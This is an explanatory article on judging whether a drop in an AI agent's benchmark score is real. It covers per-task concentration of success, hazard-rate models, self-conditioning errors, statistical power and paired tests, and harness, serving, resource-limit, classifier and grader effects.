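METR's own runs show a lot of this concentration. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded around half the time overall. METR reports that the model always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task. If GPT-5's chance of success had been 50% on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only one task in 32.

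Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same thing across 26 models and 228 tasks. If success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human, all of a model's runs on a task would have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Human time is therefore a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, and much of the apparent randomness in the average curve comes from stable differences between tasks.

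Their analysis gives another reason to be careful with the 27-minute figure. They estimated that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. In that range, a small difference in success rate can move the 80% horizon by many minutes, so two models with 80% horizons of 15 and 27 minutes may be almost equally dependable.

### Does the hazard fall during a run?

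In February 2026, Ord dropped his assumption that the hazard is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which a number k determines how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

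With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 should have been about 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 than the original prediction of 93. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k because its two horizons were so far apart, but the estimate was similar to those of other models, and he says this puzzles him. Horizons at higher success rates are even less certain. Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and neither clearly fits the data better.

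Inferring a falling hazard from the curve has a deeper problem, which Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper. If tasks differ in difficulty, the hard ones account for most of the failures at short lengths, and the successes at long lengths come mostly from the easy ones. The average hazard then falls with length even if the hazard within every task is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mix of tasks with constant hazards can always produce METR's type of curve when its 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5. A hazard that rises during each task could also produce the same curve, given a suitable spread of difficulty.

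Zhao addresses this problem by looking at pairs of runs. If the hazard is constant within a task, a model is as likely to pass the task in both runs as it is to pass a task of the same kind that is twice as long in one run. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a task, the equivalent single-run task is more than twice as long, and if the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long.

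In METR's published runs, no model showed a statistically clear fall in hazard. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the pairs suggested that the hazard rose. Results on the revised suite were less consistent. Nine of its ten strongest models showed the same pattern in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. Even a clear rise could mean either that mistakes become more likely late in a run or that long tasks are harder per minute than short ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require experiments that observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao's paper is also a new, single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code, although Zhao states that he checked the results himself.

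The half-life formula's failure on Opus 4.5 shows that tasks don't all have the same hazard rate, but it doesn't show how the model's errors are distributed within a run.

### Models that err more after their own errors

It is easier to see what happens inside a run when all the steps are equally hard, but this is seldom the case in ordinary benchmarks. For example, *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as tasks required more turns in sequence, but tasks with more turns may also be harder in other ways.

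Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning and no knowledge beyond what the model is given. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn it gets a word, looks up the number, and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first.

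Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

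The researchers considered two possible causes of the drop in accuracy. The growing conversation might make the task harder, or the models might make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, which the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate these, they rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Length affected larger models less, and the largest, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they were still just as susceptible to wrong answers in the history.

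Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that don't reason, but telling models to check their previous total did not solve the problem. Gemma3 models improved at first and then ran out of context space, while the reasoning Qwen3 models made mistakes in the checks.

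The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. These are 2025 models, but the figures show that step accuracy can vary widely in ways a short test doesn't reveal. The last column assumes independent errors at a constant rate.

| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
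| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Adding numbers is very different from agentic work, where a model can choose among many actions and may have several right ways to proceed. Sinha and colleagues therefore reviewed published records of failed runs on three agentic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They concede that such judgments are subjective. The resemblance also can't show that an earlier mistake caused the later ones, which their tests with rewritten histories could show.

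### Follow-up work in 2026

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, is the closest thing to a replication, although it uses a different task and mainly one small model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning. The model keeps a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it increases a counter by one, adds two numbers, and says whether it has seen the current record before. Serval scored the three parts separately, and they behaved very differently:

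- The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps.
- Errors in the addition and the accompanying record code stayed at around 0.4% per step, although a modest rise is possible.
- Errors in spotting repeated records rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

The error rate may have risen because the task got harder, rather than because the model was deteriorating. In the second half, some repeats were of items from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which was impossible early in the run, and the model had more records to confuse with each other. When the original was only 5 or 40 steps back, the model was no more likely to make an error late in the run than early. A single error rate for the whole run would not show these differences.

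Serval also tested the effect of an error by changing the counter in the model's previous answer, at around step 100, to a value ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true value, the model returned to the correct count within two steps, again in all 20 runs. This differs from the effect that Sinha and colleagues measured, because the model preserved a single error without making new ones. In both cases, though, an early mistake affected later answers because it remained in the text of the conversation.

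In an agentic task, a mistake also leaves traces outside the conversation, such as a wrong booking in a database. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the self-conditioning experiments had no external environment, so they could not separate the effect of a false record from the effect of an environment that is actually wrong. As its title says, deleting the record of a mistake can hurt if the mistake is still in the environment. The sliding window that worked for running totals might therefore make a customer-service agent worse.

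*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small models tend to repeat the call they have just seen fail, so their repair attempts are not independent. If each attempt had a 50% chance of fixing an error, three independent attempts would fix 87.5% of errors, but three attempts that all made the same call would still fix only 50%.

The experiments with rewritten histories show that a run can have a high average error rate because one early error led to many others. A newer model could then do worse because it is slightly more likely to make that early error. However, the experiments used open models, and the effect vanished in those that reason, so none of this shows that a recent Claude model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier ones.

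### Harmless steps and repeated misunderstandings

The formula also treats every step as critical. In the airline task from τ-bench, an unnecessary lookup does no harm, but one wrong change to the database fails the run. If only 20 of 100 steps are critical, a model with a 1% error rate that can't repair its mistakes succeeds about 82% of the time. If all 100 steps are critical, a model with the same error rate that repairs 80% of its errors also succeeds about 82% of the time. You therefore can't tell from a success rate, or from a drop in it, whether few steps were critical or the model repaired most of its errors.

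If each message in a Vending-Bench run had a 1% chance of containing a fatal error, only about two runs in a billion would survive all 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in three of its five runs, which would correspond to one fatal error in about 3,900 messages if every message carried the same risk. The model surely made mistakes more often than that, so most of them must have been harmless or repairable.

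The formula fails most seriously when errors aren't random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed the same wrong toolkit version in all five runs of an upgrade task because it was wrong about what to do, and changing the task's length would have made no difference.

Suppose one model fails 18% of its runs on 100-step tasks through random slips, and another fails 18% because it misunderstands those tasks, but does the rest perfectly. The formula gives both models an effective error rate of 0.2% per step, but that rate doesn't describe any of the second model's runs.

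## Whether the drop is larger than chance

Chance is the first explanation to check, because a drop that chance can account for needs no other cause. The evaluator needs to know how much the score would vary if the model had not changed. That depends on the number of tasks and runs, and on whether the evaluator compares the two models task by task.

### Which tasks, and how each run goes

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks its designers could have written, and another sample might have suited the new model better or worse. Each run can also go well or badly on a fixed task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard methods for analyzing experiments to language-model tests and showed that the two sources add up as variances. For T tasks with K runs each and success rates p_t, the standard error of the score is

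$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left[\text{Var}(p_t) + \frac{1}{K}\,\overline{p_t(1-p_t)}\right]}$$

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. The first term in the brackets is the variation in success rates between tasks, and the second is the chance variation between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

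The first term matters if you want to know whether the new model is worse at this kind of work, but you can leave it out if you only care about these particular tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that people usually care about the general ability, and criticizes published error bars that cover only the random variation between runs.

Chance alone can change a model's score by several points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). The best of ten identical runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst, depending on the setup. In one pair of attempts at the same task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed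 by a few words. One attempt then searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the one that searched the directory solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely word, did not remove the variation. It also lowered one model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a score at temperature zero would not have shown how well that model performs at a higher temperature.

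### Why 512 runs are not 512 pieces of evidence

If a model has failed a task three times, a fourth failure adds little information about how it would do on other tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare*, a 2026 evaluation of small coding agents, reports results for one model that attempted each of 128 tasks four times and succeeded in 103 of the 512 runs. In a second session it succeeded in 97. Over both sessions, it never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on only 35.

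The standard error of its score of about 19.5% depends on what you want to know:

- For these 128 tasks alone, it is 1.0 point, because most tasks come out the same way every time.
- If you treat all 512 runs as independent, it is 1.75 points.
- For tasks of this kind in general, the formula above gives about 3.0 points.

The middle figure is the easiest to calculate, but it is too large for the first question and too small for the last.

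Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences for data that come in related groups. He applied it to reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage. On one of them, DROP, the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one. Repeated runs of one task are also a related group. When every task has the same number of runs, the evaluator can average the runs of each task and calculate the error from those averages, so the example above has 128 data points instead of 512.

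Tasks can also be related to each other. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, has 84 tasks built on 11 shared game worlds. When its developers grouped the tasks by world, the standard errors grew by only about 6% on average. The effect was much larger on DROP, so evaluators have to check each benchmark separately.

### Comparing the models task by task

Two successive models usually take the same benchmark, and many tasks are hard for both. An evaluator can use this by calculating the difference between the models on each task and then averaging the differences. A task that both models always fail contributes a difference of zero, however hard it is. In a comparison of two separate averages, the same task adds to the apparent uncertainty of both. The variance of the paired difference is

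$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The last term is larger the more the two models agree on which tasks are hard.

The invented benchmark of 100 tasks shows how much pairing can help. The old model had a 95% success rate on 60 tasks, and the new model had a 60% success rate on those and 20 more, for expected scores of 57 and 48. The table gives the smallest drop, in points, that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

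| Runs per task | Two separate averages | Paired, for tasks of this kind | Paired, for these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Unlimited | 10.3 | 7.3 | 0 |

The true drop is nine points. An evaluator who compares two separate averages would not normally find it significant, even with unlimited runs. If the evaluator pairs the scores by task and uses five runs per task, the drop would typically just reach significance.

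With one run per task, the paired comparison is a sign test, which counts only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails. If the models are equally good, each should win about half of those tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored ten points higher than Claude Opus 4 on 50 airline tasks, a net gain of five tasks. If it gained five tasks and lost none, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If it gained ten and lost five, the figure would be 30%.

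Models with equal scores can still differ on many tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) reported a three-way tie on its Senior SWE-Bench, where Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks. Together, they solved 55 different tasks, but all three solved only 13 of these. These counts imply that, on average, two of the models had 19 solved tasks in common and each solved 14 that the other did not. If two models differed on 28 tasks in this way, one would have to solve at least 20 of those 28 for its lead to be statistically significant.

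Pairing and repeated runs work best together. Wang estimates that without either technique, two typical models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Using one technique lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. However, HumanEval problems are short, so the gain may be smaller on agentic tasks.

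### How many runs a five-point drop needs

A test also needs enough power, which is the probability that it finds a real difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%. Without pairing, the number of independent runs needed per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the size of the drop, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Near a score of 50%, each product in the brackets is about 0.25. For a five-point drop, n is therefore 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570. Independent here means that every run is at a different task. With 100 tasks and one run each, the smallest drop an evaluator could detect this dependably is about 20 points.

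Wang found that pairing typically makes the standard error of the difference about the same as that of a single model's score. This halves the number of tasks needed to roughly 785, which is still far more than most agentic benchmarks have.

Running each task several times can partly make up for having too few tasks. Miller works through a case in which each model's success rates across tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. In that case, detecting a five-point drop with a paired test takes about 1,300 tasks with one run each, or about 370 with ten runs each. Even with unlimited runs, it would take about 260 tasks.

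*OpenGameEval* illustrates the limit. It ran each model 16 times on each of 84 tasks, for a total of 1,344 runs per model, not far short of 1,570. Even with pairing, the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power was 9.2 points for the median pair of models.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per model are enough to detect a difference of two points. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so this means 4,500 attempts per model. Their calculation accounts only for random variation between runs, so it applies to those 500 tasks and not to software repair in general.

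Many published differences are smaller than any of these thresholds. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, 2026) found that the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified span 3.6 points, while the smallest difference the benchmark can detect with 80% power is about 6.3 points. Outside agentic testing, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that 4 of the 9 neighboring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark, were too close to separate by the same standard.

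The number of benchmarks the new model was tested on also matters. An unchanged model tested on 20 independent benchmarks has a 40% chance of showing a significant drop on at least one. A drop chosen because it was the largest therefore needs stronger evidence, ideally from fresh runs.

### Three finishes in ten runs, then six

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had finished in 6 of 10.

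The success rate doubled, but the counts are too small to establish an improvement. If the nine finishes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, they would split at least this unevenly between the two checkpoints 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). The result would be the same if the counts were reversed and the newer checkpoint appeared to have lost half its success rate.

The older checkpoint finished 3 runs, so the newer one would have needed to finish 9 for the difference to be statistically significant, since 8 gives a p-value of 0.07. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

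AISI had other reasons to describe the newer checkpoint as stronger. The newer checkpoint finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, and the older one had never finished it. If the older one also had ten runs there, the two ranges together give a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but short of the usual threshold for significance. Comparing the number of steps completed in each run would be more informative than counting finishes, which treats a run that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 3. The older checkpoint completed 22 steps on average.

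Vending-Bench 2 is a single long task, so more runs of it can't show whether Claude Opus 4.8 is worse at business work in general. A few runs could show a drop on the benchmark itself. If each model had five runs and every balance from Opus 4.8 was below every balance from Opus 4.7, a rank-based test would give a p-value of 0.008. Anthropic published only averages, so outsiders can't run this test.

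### Large and small gaps on sudo L7

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 60 tasks written by senior engineers, with three runs per task. To pass, a run has to meet every criterion that the task's author marked as essential, which can include warning the user about a risk. The public leaderboard gives one score per model and no results for individual tasks, so the researchers calculated the narrowest and widest intervals that the scores allow.

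The interval depends on ρ, the correlation between two runs of the same task by the same model. The variance of a score p is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{60}\cdot\frac{1+2\rho}{3}$$

If ρ is 0, all 180 runs count as independent, and the 95% interval at a score of 50% is 7.3 points either way. If ρ is 1, the three runs of a task always agree, so there are effectively only 60 runs and the interval is 12.7 points either way. The actual interval is probably closer to 12.7 points. On Toolathlon, which also had three runs per task, the published results for Opus 4.8 imply a ρ of about 0.73, which would give an interval of about 11.5 points either way here.

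Claude Fable 5.2 scored 52.2%, up from 32.2% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The interval for a difference between two models is wider than for a single score, but the 20-point rise exceeds even a conservative interval of 17.3 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.1%. The 4.5-point gap is less than half of even the optimistic interval for a difference, about 10.3 points, so it is no evidence that Opus 5.5 is worse at this work or that the two are equal. When Heiner and colleagues compared them task by task internally, each model passed tasks that the other failed. Opus 5.5 tended to investigate more deeply, and Sonnet 5.5 was more careful about what it claimed. Results for each task would also allow a paired test, which could detect smaller gaps.

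Even the 20-point result rules out only chance. A statistical test can't show whether the gap comes from a better model or from a change in the machines or harness, since either would move the scores just as consistently.

### Noise in the score and unreliability on a task

Random variation between runs makes a model unreliable and its score uncertain, but more runs reduce only the uncertainty. In the invented example, with one run per task, the narrow model always scores exactly 48. The new model has the same expected score, but with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

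With 100 runs per task, the standard deviation of the new model's average falls to about 0.4 points. The evaluator now knows that the score is very close to 48, but the model still fails 40% of its runs on each task it can solve, so a very unreliable model can have a narrow error bar.

Repeated runs reveal this unreliability if the evaluator keeps their results separate. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is an extreme example, with 52 runs of each tested combination on a single coding task, and it treats the spread of the results as a finding in its own right. For a pass-or-fail benchmark, publishing how many runs each model passed on each task is enough, and a paired test needs the same counts.

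## Test conditions that imitate unreliability

A drop too large to be chance can still come from the harness, the machines, the service that delivers the model's answers, or the grader, rather than from the model itself. If a rate limit or a crashed machine ends 10% of runs at random, a model that would otherwise pass a task every time passes it in 90% of runs, and passes all of five runs only 59% of the time. Pass^k falls and pass@k holds steady, as they would with an unreliable model. If the fault hits the same tasks every time, for example because a tool is missing, pass@k falls too and the model looks less capable.

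### Harnesses that suit one model better than another

Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Weaker models generally depended more on the harness.

A harness tuned to an older model may include instructions that correct habits the new model doesn't have, or that conflict with habits it does have. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describes a small example from ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark in which a model has to locate buttons and menus in screenshots. The prompt stated the size of each image including some padding. Mythos 5 sometimes found the same image on its file system with a different size, and the mismatch confused it. Anthropic corrected the prompt and retested all the earlier models with it.

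Even then, Mythos 5 scored 90.7% with Python, while its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 93.0%. Without Python, Mythos 5 scored eight points higher than its predecessor. The faulty prompt can't explain a drop that remained after the repair, and Anthropic offers no other explanation.

An instruction written for a new model can also lower its scores. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a 25-word limit on text between tool calls, which the company added to Claude Code's prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 was verbose. Several weeks of internal testing showed no problem. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and removed it on 20 April. Anyone who compared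 Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during those days with older results for Opus 4.6 measured the effect of the instruction as well as the difference between the models.

Evaluators can expose an effect of this kind by running each model in more than one harness. The official leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists two models both in their developer's own harness and in Terminus 2, a common one:

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 |
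|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |

GPT-5.5 is marginally ahead in the first column and Fable 5 is ahead in the second, but the margins of error (about two points on each score) are too wide to establish either lead. Comparing scores from different columns would be more misleading. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% in Claude Code, and Fable 5 scored 4.2 points higher in the same harness, but using Fable 5's Terminus 2 score instead would show a gain of only 1.5 points.

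A harness can also change while keeping the same name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a significant upgrade to its harness in February 2026, so a score from before the upgrade isn't a fair baseline for a model tested after it.

### Faults in the service that delivers the model

Most evaluators reach a model through an API, a service that receives text over the internet and returns the model's answer. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or incomplete answers, sometimes because they enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. A few answers took longer than the ten minutes allowed. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted the answer as wrong if the request still failed.

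According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6, one of the newer models in the comparison, scored around 80% through the best providers and below 40% through the worst. Epoch AI found that providers served this model noticeably worse than the older Qwen3, and says that new releases often come with bugs that providers fix over time. Evaluators want to test a model as soon as it appears, when these bugs are most common. An agentic run is also more likely to be affected than a single question, because it sends many requests and any one of them may fail.

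The interface used to call a model can also affect its score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points on τ-bench between its own API and the standard format that most providers support. Epoch AI found that one provider never received the effort setting for an open model, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator can easily spot this fault by comparing several settings, but not by testing only the highest.

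Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how, from 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts and got worse answers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share was 16%. If every request had carried an independent 0.8% risk, 55% of runs with 100 requests would have included at least one bad answer. But the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Sticky routing affects fewer runs but harms them for much of their length, which in a table of results looks like a model that performs inconsistently from run to run.

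A second fault made Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 occasionally produce very improbable text, such as Thai characters in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting. The company says this was because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and the evaluations were noisy. It has since committed to running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

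The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 looked even more like model unreliability. To save time, Anthropic changed the product to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The API was unaffected, so benchmarks that called the model directly would not have shown the problem.

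An evaluator can check for faults like these by retesting the old model alongside the new one. If the old model also scores lower than it used to, the service or the harness has probably changed. Retesting doesn't detect faults that affect only the new model, such as problems with how a new release is served. To find those, the evaluator needs a log of every failed or truncated answer.

### Memory limits

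In agentic coding tests, the evaluator gives each run a container, an isolated environment with a guaranteed amount of memory and a maximum. If the run exceeds the maximum, the system kills it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an initial setup that used the recommended value for both, so even a momentary spike above it ended the run. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

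Anthropic then ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks throughout:

| Ceiling | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as high | 2.1% | within noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended value removed almost two thirds of the errors but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. An evaluator who counted every crash as a lost pass would therefore overstate how much crashes lowered the score.

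Above that level, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6. The model could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task, fitting a statistical network, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and pass.

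A memory limit could easily make a newer model look worse. If the model uses tools that need more memory than its predecessor's, it will fail the same tasks in every run, and the evaluator will infer lower capability from the lower pass@k. Running those tasks again with more memory would show whether the model can solve them. The effect is smaller on less demanding work. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

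Anthropic recommends skepticism about leaderboard differences below three points unless the resource settings are known and match. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this.

### Time, tokens and effort

Whether a model finishes an agentic test within the time limit depends partly on how fast the provider's computers produce text. Suppose a model needs 200,000 tokens to finish a task and the limit is one hour. At 80 tokens per second it finishes in 42 minutes, but at 50 it would need 67 minutes, so it fails. If the speed or the length of the reasoning varies from run to run, the model passes some runs and fails others even though its work is equally good. Newer models often reason for longer, so they are more likely to hit a limit that older models never reached.

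Anthropic warned in its system card for Mythos Preview that tight time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 could hide real improvements. Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard limits, which also included a budget of one million tokens per task, according to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. It scored 92.1% on the repaired tasks of version 2.1 with four hours per task, roughly four times the original limit. Because Anthropic changed the time limit and the tasks together, the extra time can't be credited with the whole ten-point gain. According to Snorkel AI, the repairs addressed limits that had kept valid solutions from finishing and instructions that did not match the tests.

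A limit on the length of each answer can have a similar effect. For OSWorld-Verified, where a model operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, Anthropic raised the limit per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000 and fixed a bug in the zoom tool. It then retested Mythos Preview and found that the model's earlier scores had been too low. Without the retest, the next model's lead would have looked larger than it was.

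More reasoning usually helps, but it uses time and tokens, and on very long tasks it can cause more frequent compaction. Andon Labs suggests that this compaction is why Opus 4.8 did worse at Max than at High on Vending-Bench 2. Claude Fable 5 also did best at High, with a final balance of $5,680, slightly less than Opus 4.8 earned at that setting. The original system card gave Max as Fable 5's best setting, but Anthropic corrected this two days later.

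The card's capabilities chapter doesn't explain the result or give balances for the other settings. Frequent compaction is a possible cause here too, since Vending-Bench manages the record itself and Claude's context-editing feature was off. Chance is also a possible cause, because Andon Labs saw little difference between Max and High for this model. The published account contains no evidence of timeouts.

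Tests can also end up using different effort settings by accident. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium, then restored it about a month later after complaints. A test that relied on the default would have shown Opus 4.6 getting worse even though the model hadn't changed. On Toolathlon, the public leaderboard tested Opus 4.7 at its default setting, while Anthropic used Max, so neither score is a safe baseline for the other.

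### Refusals and answers from another model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers that screen requests for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and the development of frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead. The API blocks them unless the evaluator has arranged for another model to take over. A score for Fable 5 therefore either includes some of Opus 4.8's work or counts blocked requests as failures.

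*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects the results of several outside testers. Artificial Analysis, which publishes an index of ten tests, found that Opus 4.8 stepped in on about 8% of tasks. Vals AI published its scores both ways:

| Test | Refusals answered by Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
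| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score hardly changed, but the science score fell by almost 38 points, and its rank dropped from second to 94th. GPQA Diamond isn't an agentic test, but an agent that needs help with biology halfway through a task would be blocked in the same way.

This happened on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, where the testers reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task and recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so the testers had to search the logs for it. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks with a switch and 22.0% overall. The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't measure the cost of switching, because the flagged tasks concern different subjects and may be harder. (The published shares also don't quite fit together.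 With 35% of tasks in the lower group, the overall rate would be 21.0%.)

Classifier blocks can look like unreliability if they depend on what the model happens to write or read during a run, since a classifier may then trigger on only some attempts at the same task. The cleanest check is to compare the same weights with the classifiers (Fable 5) and without them (Mythos 5). On LAB-Bench FigQA, a test on figures from biology papers, Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored lower and attributed this to the classifiers, not to weaker vision. On Toolathlon's office tasks, both versions scored 61.7%. Fable 5 passed 55.6% of tasks in all three runs and Mythos 5 passed 58.3%, a difference of three tasks, which could easily be chance. Outside testers couldn't make this comparison because Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners.

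### Graders, leaks and broken tasks

A grader that accepts one model's usual way of answering but rejects another's changes the difference between their scores, while broken tasks that both models always fail do not. BenchCAD, which tests models on writing programs that draw machine parts, had a grader that expected shapes in one format. GPT-5.5 and similar models often produced an equivalent shape in another format and got an error. Anthropic changed the grader to accept both formats.

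Flawed tasks are common even in widely used benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. The most direct way to find flawed tasks is to read the newer model's failed runs on tasks that the older model passed.

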